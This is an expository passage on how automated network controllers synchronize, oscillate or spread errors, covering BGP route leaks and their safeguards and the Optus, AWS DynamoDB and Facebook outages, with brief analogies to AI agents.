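Staggered controllers can also become synchronized over time. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) examines this in routers that send messages at regular intervals. In 1988, Floyd and Jacobson observed a network at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory where each router sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all of them were sending at the same time. Network designers had usually assumed that such messages would stay spread out, because the routers were independent and had started at different times.

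In their model, a router resets its timer only after it has sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy, each has two messages to deal with, its own and the other's, and both finish at the same moment. They then reset their timers together and will probably send together next time.

Such a group tends to grow. Each member has to process the messages of all the others, so each round takes the group slightly longer than it takes a single router. The group's messages come later and later relative to those of other routers, until they coincide with another router's and that router joins the group. Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with an average timer setting of 121 seconds and a processing time of 0.11 seconds per message. In one run, all 20 were synchronized after about a day. In another, which differed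 only in its random numbers, groups of up to five formed but broke up again.

Small random variations in the timers break groups up. Whether they do so faster than groups form depends on the number of routers, and the change is abrupt. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that adding a single router can turn a network that is almost never in step into one that almost always is. In one of their settings this happened at 22 routers, though they don't trust the model to predict the exact number. An engineer who tests a small network may therefore see no sign of the problem.

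The proposed remedy is to add much more randomness than seems necessary. Under a wide range of conditions, a random variation of at least ten times the processing time quickly breaks up synchronized groups. A simpler rule is to draw each interval at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal length, so a 120-second timer would run for between 60 and 180 seconds. A timer that ignores the router's other work would also keep routers from drifting into step, but routers that started together, for instance after a power cut, would then stay in step forever.

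There is little evidence that this synchronization did real damage. In 1992 Floyd and Jacobson found that at least 3 percent of their test packets to Harvard and MIT were lost, and in one run to MIT the losses came every 90 seconds. The routers along the way couldn't forward packets while they processed large routing updates. This shows that periodic messages can disrupt traffic, but not that the routers were synchronized. Floyd and Jacobson say they have no direct evidence that synchronization itself caused harm.

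Random timing still became part of the internet's standards. Under an earlier version of BGP, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.2.3.3 Jitter* reproduces, designers should multiply several timers by a random factor so that a router's messages don't bunch up.

### Separate networks, shared links

The ARPANET's nodes all belonged to one network and received the same reports. Controllers with different owners can swing together too, even if they never exchange a message.

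Gao, Dovrolis and Zegura (2006, *Avoiding Oscillations due to Intelligent Route Control Systems*) studied devices that measure the paths through a company's different internet providers and move outgoing traffic to the best one. Even a single device can oscillate. If it finds 1 percent of packets lost on one path and none on the other, it switches. Its own traffic may then cause losses on the new path and end them on the old one, leading the device to switch back. Measuring each path's spare capacity instead of its performance avoids this problem.

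Several devices can still synchronize because they average their measurements over time. Suppose two devices each take ten samples a second, and the first decides one sample earlier than the second. The first moves to the emptier path. The second has already collected nine of its ten samples, so its average still shows that path as emptier, and it moves there too. Gao and colleagues simulated 20 devices with starting times spread at random over a second, and their traffic still swung back and forth every two seconds. Averaging helped to cause these swings, although it had slowed the swings in the ARPANET as part of that network's repair.

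Randomizing the decision itself worked. When a device found a better path, it switched only with a certain probability. In simulations of 100 networks sending traffic over four links, this and three similar methods reduced losses by a factor of ten or more. Any switching probability between 0.001 and 0.1 was low enough, but losses rose considerably when it exceeded 0.2. This limit is much lower than the two-thirds in the invented example, probably because these devices used partly outdated averages and moved all their traffic at once.

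Caution can do harm when conditions change quickly. Gao and colleagues found that if other traffic causes short bursts of congestion, the devices help only if they detect each burst and switch in much less time than the burst lasts. Otherwise they make things worse. Gao and colleagues also assumed in their simulations that such devices controlled at least half the traffic, which they acknowledged was not yet true.

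Keralapura, Chuah and colleagues (2008) found the same problem in overlay networks, in which the computers at the ends of the network choose their own routes across the internet. In *Race Conditions in Coexisting Overlay Networks*, they calculated that two such networks had a non-negligible chance of synchronizing.

Random choice is also only a partial substitute for agreement. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) give a small example in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, an older study that went online long after they wrote it. A router sends out two packets at a time. The fast link takes one unit of time but has room for only one packet, and a lost packet counts as 21 units. The slow link takes six units and has room for both. The total is 22 units if both packets take the fast link, 12 if both take the slow link, and only 7 if they take one each. But the router chooses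 for each packet separately, so the best it can do is pick the fast link a quarter of the time, for an average total of 10.75. Their learning program found this mixture by trial and error.

In August 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers websites for their owners, and Amazon made conflicting attempts to manage the same congestion, though people were making the decisions (Cloudflare, 2025). Requests from a single customer in Amazon's cloud had doubled the traffic from Cloudflare to one of Amazon's regions and filled the direct links. Ten minutes later Amazon began to withdraw BGP routes from the full links, and the traffic moved to another set of links and filled those too. Cloudflare's engineers couldn't use the paths that still had room, because Amazon had withdrawn its routes there as well. The congestion ended after three hours, once Cloudflare had rate-limited the customer and rerouted traffic.

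This was half a swing at most, and one of the direct links was running at half capacity, which made it worse. But Cloudflare plans to automate many of the actions its engineers took by hand. It is also working with Amazon to keep the two companies' adjustments from conflicting, which matters more if programs make them.

### When controllers disagree

Independent controllers can also overload a network without swinging. Large cloud companies used to have one central program that calculated paths for their entire private network every few minutes. A fault in that program could take down the whole network, so some companies have divided it into slices, each with its own controller. The controllers share no information, to keep a fault in one slice from spreading to the others.

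In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) describe controllers that each measure demand for themselves and never get quite the same results. On one large commercial network, estimates for the same period differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all pairs of locations. The controllers then use linear programming to find the best set of paths. Its answers tend to lie at the extremes of what is possible, so a slightly different estimate can make the answer jump from one extreme to another.

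Suppose 150 gigabits per second have to cross two slices over two possible paths. The first controller puts 100 on one path and 50 on the other, and the second plans the reverse. At the border between the slices, 100 gigabits per second then arrive on a path where the second controller has allowed for 50. Devraj and colleagues found that such mismatches could load links to 30 percent above capacity.

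Their solution changes what each controller tries to minimize, by adding a penalty for busy links:

λ × (u₁² + u₂² + …)

Each u is the fraction of a link's capacity in use, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If one of two links is full and the other empty, the penalty is λ, but if both are half full it is only 0.5λ. Without the squares, the penalty would be the same in both cases. With the penalty there is a single best answer, and it changes only slightly when the estimates change. In simulations based on the differences measured between real controllers, the penalty reduced traffic above capacity to a fourteenth of that under an existing method in the worst case, without any communication between controllers.

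This again lowers the gain, this time in response to measurement errors. Random staggering suits controllers that compete for spare capacity, but it would not help here, because these controllers' decisions have to fit together and the trouble comes from controllers acting differently. The ARPANET's engineers had the same reason not to let some nodes recalculate later than others.

### Computers that choose their own paths

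Newer network designs let the sending computer choose among tens or hundreds of paths. *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion* (Keshvadi, 2025) models computers that check the load on every path at regular steps. A computer that isn't already on the emptiest path moves there with a fixed probability ρ. The load then rotates among the paths because the emptiest one receives computers from all the others and becomes the fullest, then drains over the following steps until it is the emptiest again and refills.

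The case of two paths is easy to work out. If a fraction x of the computers is on the fuller path, (1 − ρ)x of them are still there one step later. For the pattern to repeat, this has to equal the share that was on the emptier path, 1 − x. Therefore

x = 1 / (2 − ρ)

If the computers move with a probability of 0.1, the fuller path has about 53 percent of them. At 0.5 it has 67 percent, and at 1 it has them all. The model's rule therefore implies that faster movement makes the numbers less even, although Keshvadi states the opposite. A low probability makes the swings small but never ends them, because a computer is as likely to move for a tiny difference in load as for a large one. In the example with half the controllers, by contrast, the reaction shrank along with the imbalance.

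When there are many paths, the swings depend on how many of them each computer can check. In Keshvadi's simulations, computers that could check every path produced swings up to 40 percent smaller when the number of paths rose to 50. When each could check only five of the 50, they no longer all switched to the same path, and the network-wide swings disappeared. But the load remained uneven, with some paths underused because no computer happened to check them and others repeatedly overloaded.

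It is unclear how much harm this would do on a working network. Keshvadi's model assumes identical paths and computers that all react at the same instant, which makes network-wide swings more likely than in practice. No measurements from a live network have confirmed the unevenness yet.

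## How does one network's routing mistake spread to others?

The ARPANET's nodes switched routes at the same time because they overreacted to accurate reports. In BGP, networks can also pass on incorrect reports because they trust the neighbours that sent them. One AI agent may accept another's mistake in much the same way.

### Who announces what to whom

Nobody is in charge of the internet's routing. According to APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), a network operator can join without getting permission or showing that its staff are competent. The operator opens BGP sessions with one or two neighbouring networks, probably pays a fee, and can then announce routes to the world.

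What it should announce depends on who pays whom. As Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang explain in *BGP Role model* (2026), a customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers usually exchange traffic without charge. Two rules follow:

- A network announces its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone.
- It announces routes from a provider or a peer only to its customers.

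A network that broke the second rule would carry traffic between two of its providers without being paid, probably on links too small to handle it. BGP doesn't enforce either rule, so each network's engineers have to configure both by hand for every session.

When a router has several routes to the same block of addresses, it normally chooses one learned from a customer, because customers pay the network to carry their traffic. If the routes come from similar neighbours, it generally chooses the one that passes through the fewest networks.

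These preferences apply only to routes for exactly the same block. If one route covers a block and another covers only part of it, traffic for that part follows the more specific route, however long its path is and whoever sent it. Cloudflare, for example, announces the block 104.20.0.0/20. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so this block has 2¹² or 4,096 addresses. A route to 104.20.0.0/21 covers the first 2,048 of them, and every router that accepts it will send traffic for those addresses along it instead of Cloudflare's own route.

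### A leak with three networks

*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (RFC 7908; Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a route leak as the spread of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope". The two rules usually set that scope.

Suppose that a bakery, Hill, buys internet access from two providers, Northline and Southline, which are peers of each other.

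1. Northline announces to Hill a route to one of Northline's other customers, a bank. This is normal, since providers send their customers everything.
2. Hill's router, wrongly configured, announces the route to Southline.
3. Southline already has a route to the bank directly from Northline, but it prefers Hill's because Hill is a customer.
4. Southline announces Hill's route to all its own customers, peers and providers.
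5. Traffic for the bank now runs from Southline through the bakery to Northline. Hill's links can't carry it all, and much of it is lost.

Only Hill broke the rules, but the mistake spread so widely because Southline treated the route as it would any customer's. Such leaks can be very large. In one example from Sriram and colleagues, Telekom Malaysia leaked about 179,000 routes, which the carrier Level 3 accepted and passed on.

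They list six types of leak, but the simpler division in Madory's *Beyond Their Intended Scope* (2025) is more useful for choosing safeguards. A network can wrongly announce a block as its own, or it can wrongly insert itself into the path to a block that belongs to someone else. Hill's leak is the second kind, a path error.

### The leak of 24 June 2019

DQE Communications, a small internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimiser made by Noction. Like the devices Gao and colleagues studied, it automatically moves traffic onto better paths. It can split a block of addresses into smaller blocks and send traffic for each along a different path. For instance, it had split Cloudflare's 104.20.0.0/20 into two halves. Only DQE was supposed to receive the routes to these smaller blocks.

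Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today* (2019) describes how the routes spread beyond DQE's network. DQE announced them to a customer, the steel manufacturer Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny also bought internet access from Verizon, one of the world's largest carriers, and announced the routes to Verizon. Verizon accepted them and announced them to its own neighbouring networks.

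In the bakery's leak, other networks could compare the leaked route with the proper one, and many would have kept the proper one. The 2019 leak was similar, but its routes were more specific than the real ones, so every router that accepted them used them. Those routers sent traffic for some of the world's busiest websites toward a steel company in Pittsburgh.

Levy (2019) traced the leak through a public archive of routing messages in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*. Leaked Cloudflare routes were visible there for just over two hours, from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC. The leak contained routes to about 2,400 networks. The Register's *BGP super-blunder* reported that it covered more than 20,000 blocks of addresses, roughly 2 percent of the internet, and affected companies including Facebook and Amazon. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15 percent of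 its worldwide traffic.

Cloudflare's engineers tried to phone DQE and Verizon, where it was early morning. They reached DQE, which stopped announcing the routes to Allegheny, and internet traffic returned to normal. Verizon had still not replied more than eight hours later. It told The Register only that some of its home internet customers had had an "intermittent disruption".

Several of the largest carriers, including Cogent, Sprint, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, accepted the routes from Verizon. Telia, NTT and AT&T each had a simple filter that blocked them. The largest carriers connect directly to one another, so a route from one of them should never have another of them further along its path. The leaked paths ran from Verizon through Allegheny and DQE to Level 3 or Cogent, and then to Cloudflare, so the filter rejected them.

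### Later leaks

On 1 April 2025 Voxility, a company that defends customers against floods of malicious traffic, began sending routes it had learned from peers to its provider, Lumen. Lumen preferred these routes to its existing ones because Voxility was a customer. In one of Madory's examples, Lumen normally reached an Australian provider through a connection in San Jose, but during the leak it used one in Bucharest.

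The leak spread further because Yahoo had made some paths to its network look longer than they were. Networks commonly do this to reduce traffic on a link, by listing their own number several times in the path. As a result, the carrier GTT's usual path to one of Yahoo's address blocks had five entries. The leaked path had only three, so GTT switched to it. Of the traffic that followed the leaked paths, 40 percent was bound for South Korea and 16 percent for Vietnam. Judging by the routes that spread furthest, more traffic was lost than took the detour.

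Madory doesn't say whether Voxility's defence system or a person caused the leak. In other cases, the companies responsible have blamed automation. Angola Cables told the Internet Society that an automation error caused its May 2023 leak (*BGP Route Leak at Angola Cables Slows Connectivity for Many Australians*). Early in 2026, Cloudflare leaked some routes from Miami because of an error in an automated routing policy.

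A month after the Voxility leak, the American provider Cox announced 4,651 routes by mistake, and hardly anyone noticed.

| Leak | Routes | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny and Verizon, June 2019 | Over 20,000 | 2 hours | Major websites unreachable from large parts of the internet |
| Angola Cables, May 2023 | Thousands | 3 hours | Slow or failed connections from Australia to American services |
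| Voxility, April 2025 | 31,258 | Up to 20 minutes | Lost and misdirected traffic in many countries |
| Cox, May 2025 | 4,651 | Nearly 5 hours | Little noticed |

The Cox leak lasted three or four hours according to APNIC's text, but almost five according to its log of routing updates. It was smaller than the others, but it did so little harm mainly because many networks checked the routes and dropped them.

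### Filters and route limits

The oldest safeguard is a list of the address blocks each customer may announce. Networks register their blocks in public databases, which a provider can use to build a filter that rejects announcements of any other block. Levy found only one block registered for Allegheny, so Verizon could have stopped the 2019 leak with a one-line filter.

Filters like this work less well on customers that carry traffic for many other networks. Voxility's registered list covered 28,720 networks and 875,309 blocks of older-format (IPv4) addresses alone, so a filter built from it would have let almost anything through. The filter used by Telia, NTT and AT&T would also have missed this leak, at least in Madory's examples, because the leaked paths in those examples contained no second large carrier.

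A route limit, which is cruder, closes the session with a neighbour that sends more than a preset number of routes. Cloudflare argued that a limit at Verizon would have prevented the 2019 leak, and the Internet Society made the same point about Angola Cables, which normally sent its neighbours only a few hundred routes. A limit doesn't stop a small leak, even if the routes are very important. Closing the session also cuts off the neighbour's good routes, so setting the limit too low causes an outage.

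### Signed origins

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block publish a signed record of which network may announce it and how specific the announcement may be. A router that uses these records classifies each route as valid, invalid or, if no signed record covers the block, unknown. Networks that have turned on this check drop invalid routes.

In 2019 Cloudflare had already signed a record for 104.20.0.0/20 that allowed no routes more specific than /20. This made the optimiser's /21 routes invalid even though they named Cloudflare as their origin. AT&T dropped invalid routes, so it would have rejected them for this reason as well, but most networks didn't yet check whether routes were valid. Many did by the time of the Cox leak, in which 4,644 of the 4,651 routes were invalid.

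RPKI had no effect on the Voxility and Angola Cables leaks because the leaked routes had wrong paths but correct origins, and nearly all the address blocks were their normal size.

Use of RPKI has grown quickly. According to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, 14 percent of routes under the older addressing system were valid in 2019. Gorman (2026), in *Routing Security Update*, puts the share at 61.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026, and at 65.5 percent under the newer system. Until recently, the largest gap in coverage was in China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* (2026) reports that signed records covered 4 percent of the country's routes in April 2026 and 81 percent by July.

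These figures count signatures, which protect nobody unless other networks check them. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many large carriers now drop them. Sparkle, the Telecom Italia network that had accepted the 2019 leak, started dropping invalid routes only in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

A wrong record can also do damage. Kentik mentions that a mistake in North Korea's records took the country's tiny internet offline.

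### Role labels

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has tried to build the two rules into BGP. Under its *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* (RFC 9234), two routers exchange their roles (customer, provider or peer) when they try to open a session. If the roles are incompatible, the session doesn't open, and the engineers discover the misunderstanding before it can cause a leak.

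The routers also attach a label called "Only to Customer" the first time a route goes to a peer or a customer. After that, the route may only go to customers. In the bakery's case, Northline labels the route to the bank when sending it to Hill. If Hill's router follows the standard, it won't send the route to Southline. If Hill's router ignores the standard and sends it anyway, Southline's router rejects the route, because a route from a customer should never carry that label.

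The standard protects some early adopters more than others. A router that follows it adds the label to a provider's routes if the provider has left it off, so Allegheny could have prevented the 2019 leak even if no other network had adopted the standard. Verizon could not have prevented the leak by adopting the standard alone, because the routes would have arrived without labels and looked like any other customer's routes.

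Few networks use the labels so far. Over three months in 2026, Herdes and colleagues found 67 networks that set them, counting only those connected directly to Cloudflare. Some of the earliest users were internet exchanges, where a single server passes routes between many members. Laager (2024) quotes a message that lists exchanges in Calgary and France. Juniper's routers and several open-source programs support the labels, and Cisco has announced support for one of its systems, but as of August 2026 Arista, Nokia and Huawei did not support them.

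The label isn't signed, and any network on the path can remove it. When Herdes and colleagues announced labelled test routes from all of Cloudflare's locations, the label was missing from a third of the paths they collected under the older addressing system. Two large carriers, GTT and Arelion, appeared in nearly all of these paths. Both confirmed that they removed the label deliberately, because malformed attributes had closed sessions in earlier incidents. Removing it also weakened the defence against route leaks. Arelion, which had blocked the 2019 leak when it was called Telia, soon started to let the label through. GTT had not done so when Herdes and colleagues published.

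### Signed paths

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) extends RPKI from checking a route's origin to checking its path. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and routers use these lists to detect leaks, as Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* (2026). A legitimate route climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. The router checks the climb from one end of the path and the descent from the other. If the two don't meet, the route has gone down to a customer and back up, which means a network leaked it.

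Before a route reaches a network from its customer, each network along the path should have passed it to a provider. The leaked path that Verizon received in 2019 went from Cloudflare up to Level 3, and then to DQE. The largest carriers, such as Level 3, have no providers, and ASPA has a special entry that states this. If Level 3 had published that entry and Verizon had checked it, Verizon would have known that DQE could not be Level 3's provider and could have dropped the route. Similarly, Lumen could have rejected any route in the Voxility leak whose origin network had published a provider list that didn't include Voxility.

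ASPA doesn't stop a provider from inventing a peer connection to attract its own customers' traffic, because its lists contain only providers. If a network forgets to list one of its providers, other networks may also drop its traffic.

Adoption is at an early stage. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counts 556 networks with a published list at the end of 2025, about 0.5 percent of all networks, up from 87 a year before. APNIC expected the standard to be finished in late 2026 at the earliest.

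### Who benefits from a filter

A provider has to keep its filters up to date, and a mistake in the list can block a paying customer, who then complains. Most of the benefit of a correct filter goes to companies like Cloudflare that pay the provider nothing for it. Cloudflare was therefore not quite fair when it blamed "sloppiness or laziness" for Verizon's missing filters and said that they would have cost Verizon nothing. *Flexsealing BGP Against Route Leaks* (2020), which studies filters between large carriers, calls the two sides the "protector" and the "protected".

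Networks have some incentive to filter incoming routes, because bad ones can cut their own users off from websites, as happened to Verizon's users in 2019. They have much less incentive to check the routes they announce. Cox dropped invalid routes from other networks but didn't apply the same test to its own announcements. Doing so would have prevented its leak entirely. In a comment on APNIC's analysis, one engineer argued that a network can't check itself this way, so the rest of the internet has to stop its leaks. Geoff Huston of APNIC strongly disagreed, replying that almost every router manufacturer offers a check on outgoing routes and that leaving others to clean up is bad behaviour.

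Incentives may partly explain why signing has spread faster than filtering did. A network that signs its routes protects its own addresses, as long as enough other networks check the signatures.

Persuasion seems to have helped too. A voluntary programme, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, commits its members to filtering and to coordinating with other operators. Verizon was not a member in 2019. China Telecom, which had been involved in several major leaks, joined in late 2020, and Kentik says no major leak has involved a Chinese carrier since. This doesn't prove that joining prevented further leaks, but it suggests that the earlier ones came from poor safeguards rather than malice.

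### Route flap damping

Safeguards can themselves cause outages. In the 1990s engineers worried about routes that "flapped", or repeatedly disappeared and came back, because each change made routers all over the internet recalculate. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) set out a remedy in which a router gives a route penalty points each time the route changes, and the points fade with time. If the total passes a threshold, the router ignores the route until the total has fallen far enough. One of the standard's stated goals was to avoid slowing the recovery of routes that are usually stable.

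Route flap damping is meant to suppress routes that repeatedly disappear and return. Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that it can also suppress a route for up to an hour after that route disappears just once and comes back. Govindan had co-written the 1998 standard for damping.

The cause is how BGP reacts to a lost route. RIPE, a forum of network operators centred on Europe, explains that when a router loses its best path, it announces the next best to its neighbours. The replacement often depends on the same broken link, so it soon disappears too, and the router tries another. A distant router therefore receives several messages about a single failure and adds points for each.

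On Cisco's usual settings, a withdrawn route earned 1,000 points and a changed path 500. The threshold was 2,000. Three changes of path followed by a withdrawal make 2,500 points, and the router suppresses the route. The points halved every 15 minutes, and the router accepted the route again once they fell below 750. That takes

15 × log₂(2,500 / 750) ≈ 26 minutes

even if the link was down for only one. Pei, Massey and Zhang confirmed in simulations in 2005 that damping works as intended only on routes that flap persistently.

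The designers assumed that each message represented a separate event. Raising the threshold helps because a single failure rarely produces enough messages to reach it. RIPE reports an experiment in which the usual threshold of 2,000 reduced routing changes by 47 percent but suppressed 14 percent of all blocks at some point. Thresholds of 12,000 or more still reduced routing changes and suppressed far fewer blocks.

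### The limit that disconnected Optus

Route limits caused a much larger outage in Australia. At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, the telephone and internet company Optus lost its entire national network. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the outage affected 10.2 million subscribers. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed, although Optus first reported 229.

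An internet exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company, was upgrading its software that night. One link to Optus was out of use, so routing information reached Optus through another router with a different configuration. Far more routes than usual then spread through Optus's network. About 90 of its routers received more routes than their preset limit allowed and disconnected themselves from the core of the network.

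Optus had backup routers and links, but they didn't help because the same limit applied everywhere. Its chief executive told the committee that the company had never identified this as a risk and the network team did not know about the failsafe. The limits were Cisco's default settings, according to Optus's submission, which iTnews quotes in *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Cisco replied that its routers had performed as configured.

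The engineers spent about six hours investigating six possible explanations, including an attack and their own overnight maintenance, before alerts about the route limit led them to the cause. At 10:21 a.m., they found that resetting the routers' connections worked. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* says that staff then had to manually reboot around 100 devices at 14 sites. They restored traffic gradually to avoid a surge of control messages, and almost all customers had service again by 4 p.m.

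A phone that loses its own company's network can normally call emergency services through another company's. But some of Optus's older mobile towers kept transmitting although they could no longer carry calls. A government review concluded that phones within range stayed connected to them, and some emergency calls failed as a result. Towers that shut down completely did less harm because phones near them could switch to another network.

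A limit on accepted routes is much safer at the edge of a network, where it disconnects only the neighbour that sends too many. Madory's *Digging into the Optus Outage* (2023) suggests that Optus might have had a looser limit at its border than inside, so the extra routes would have got in and then shut down the routers behind the border. It also notes that a Cisco router that reaches its limit stays disconnected by default until somebody resets it. Optus has since reconfigured its border routers to stop large routing changes from spreading inwards.

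Removing the limits altogether would also have been risky. In July 2022, engineers at the Canadian company Rogers removed a filter inside its network. The full set of internet routes then reached the internal routers and overwhelmed them, and Rogers went down as completely as Optus later did.

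## Why can automatic repair make an outage worse and longer?

Optus's route limits disconnected routers that were working, and staff had to reconnect them by hand. Many cloud services rely on programs that disconnect a suspect machine, move its work elsewhere, bring in replacements and put everything back afterwards. This usually ends a fault before anybody notices it. Automatic repair can go wrong when two repair programs interfere with each other, or when so many machines need repair at once that the repair work overloads the system. Both happened at Amazon in October 2025.

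### The record that Amazon's programs deleted

Large outages are common. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine from six days of November 2026. An Amazon outage that began on the night of 19 October and lasted most of the following day is unusually instructive because the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explained it step by step in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*. All times here are Pacific.

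The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a list of numerical addresses for the database's load balancers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and has to change them whenever it adds capacity or a machine fails, so it uses automated controllers to update them.

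One program, the planner, monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan for which ones should receive traffic for each of the database's names, and in what proportions. Other programs, the enactors, copy the plans into DNS. AWS runs three enactors independently in separate parts of the region so that a failure of one doesn't stop the others.

An enactor picks up the latest plan and checks once that it is newer than the plan in force. It then updates the names one by one. If another enactor is updating the same name, the first retries until it succeeds. After the last name, it deletes any plans much older than the one it has just applied.

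On 19 October these routines collided. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is AWS's:

1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it. Unusually long delays then held it up at several names.
2. The planner kept working and produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up plan 150 and quickly applied it to every name.
4. Enactor A finally reached the database's main name for the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then.
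5. Enactor B started its clean-up, found that plan 100 was many generations old and deleted it. Plan 100 was now the live plan, so the main name lost all its addresses.

After this happened at 11:48 p.m., no program could find the database under its main name. The enactors couldn't repair the record because deleting the live plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all further updates.

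AWS's enactors made their changes as transactions, so two enactors could not leave a mixture of two plans. But a transaction didn't check which plan was newer. Checking again for a newer plan at the moment of writing would have prevented step 4, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have prevented step 5. The same delay between check and action causes the problem in Reid and colleagues' example of an AI agent whose permission lapses after it is checked but before the agent acts.

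The backup enactors were also part of the cause. AWS had three so that updates would continue through a failure, but having more than one made it possible for an enactor to overwrite a new plan with an old one. A single enactor that finished each plan before starting the next could not have done this.

### Twelve more hours

Engineers identified the DNS record as the source by 12:38 a.m. and had restored it by 2:25. Customers could connect again over the next quarter of an hour, as their computers discarded stored copies of the bad record. AWS nevertheless dates the end of the outage to 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after the original fault was gone. Three further problems filled that time, and each one ended only when staff stepped in:

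| Problem | Time | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Restored the record by hand |
| Overloaded server manager | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | From 4:14, limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
| Backlog of network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Reduced the load on the program that distributes the settings |
| Load balancers losing capacity | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover |

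The server manager is part of EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual machines. It holds a lease on every physical server, which is a time-limited claim that it must renew every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but the manager could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

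When the database came back, the manager began renewing the leases on all its servers. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished. The manager then queued retries, which added to the backlog.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager can process 100 attempts a second in the order they arrive, and that an attempt expires after a minute. If 3,000 servers need a lease, the last one waits half a minute and every attempt succeeds. If 30,000 need one, the last would wait five minutes. After the first minute, the manager only reaches attempts that have already expired, and each of those goes back into the queue. The manager is then working at full capacity but no attempt succeeds, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

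AWS had no established procedure for this failure, and the engineers' first few attempts to fix it didn't work. They then succeeded by limiting new requests and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. Without the limit, the restarted machines might have filled up again immediately, as the ARPANET's nodes did in 1980.

The recovery then overloaded the next program in line. A new virtual machine needs network settings before it can communicate, and the program that distributes those settings now had hours of delayed updates to process, so new machines started without a working connection. The limits on requests also stayed in place long after the queues had cleared. Engineers began to relax them at 11:23 a.m., and customers could start machines normally by 1:50 p.m.

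### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The late network settings also disrupted AWS's load balancers. A separate program regularly tests the load balancers' machines and removes any that fail from DNS, so that customers no longer reach them. On the morning of 20 October, this program put new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some tests then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.

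Test results switched between failed and healthy. The program removed a machine from DNS after each failure and put it back after the next success. This extra work slowed the tests, and the delays triggered a stronger response called failover, which takes all of a load balancer's capacity in one part of the region out of service. Failover is meant for when that part has really failed. Here it removed working machines, and the remaining ones could not always carry the traffic.

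AWS's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m. When engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., all the healthy machines came back into service and the connection errors stopped. They switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., once the rest had recovered.

Other repair programs did similar damage. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, replaces a customer's machines when their security credentials expire without renewal. That night the credentials expired and the replacement began, but no new machines were available, so the affected groups of machines got stuck halfway and could not answer queries. Staff finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after AWS officially declared the outage over.

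The site where AWS customers report problems switched to another region as planned. But a program that supplied account information started returning wrong data, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass the program only when the program failed to respond.

AWS announced these changes:

- It switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it had fixed the flaw and added protection against incorrect plans.
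- It would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause failover.
- It would test the server manager's recovery from a mass loss of leases, in addition to its existing tests at large scale.
- It would limit incoming work for the program that distributes network settings according to the length of its queue.

The limit on load balancers seems the most widely useful of these changes, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the health checks failed. Repairing the enactors is necessary, but it removes only one flaw, which AWS didn't know about until it caused an outage.

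### Facebook, October 2021

A health check also made the outage of 4 October 2021 worse, when Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. Facebook (2021) published an explanation the next day.

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network, the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had a program to catch dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

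Facebook answers DNS lookups for its own names from smaller sites around the world. The servers there announce their addresses over BGP and withdraw the announcement if they can't reach the data centres. This is a good rule when a single site loses its connection. That site may give out old information, and once it withdraws its route, lookups go to another site that is still connected.

With the backbone down, every site lost contact with the data centres and withdrew from the internet. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them. A server that can't reach the data centres can't distinguish a local fault from one affecting every site. AT&T's switches had a similar weakness in 1990, when each shut itself down to protect the others.

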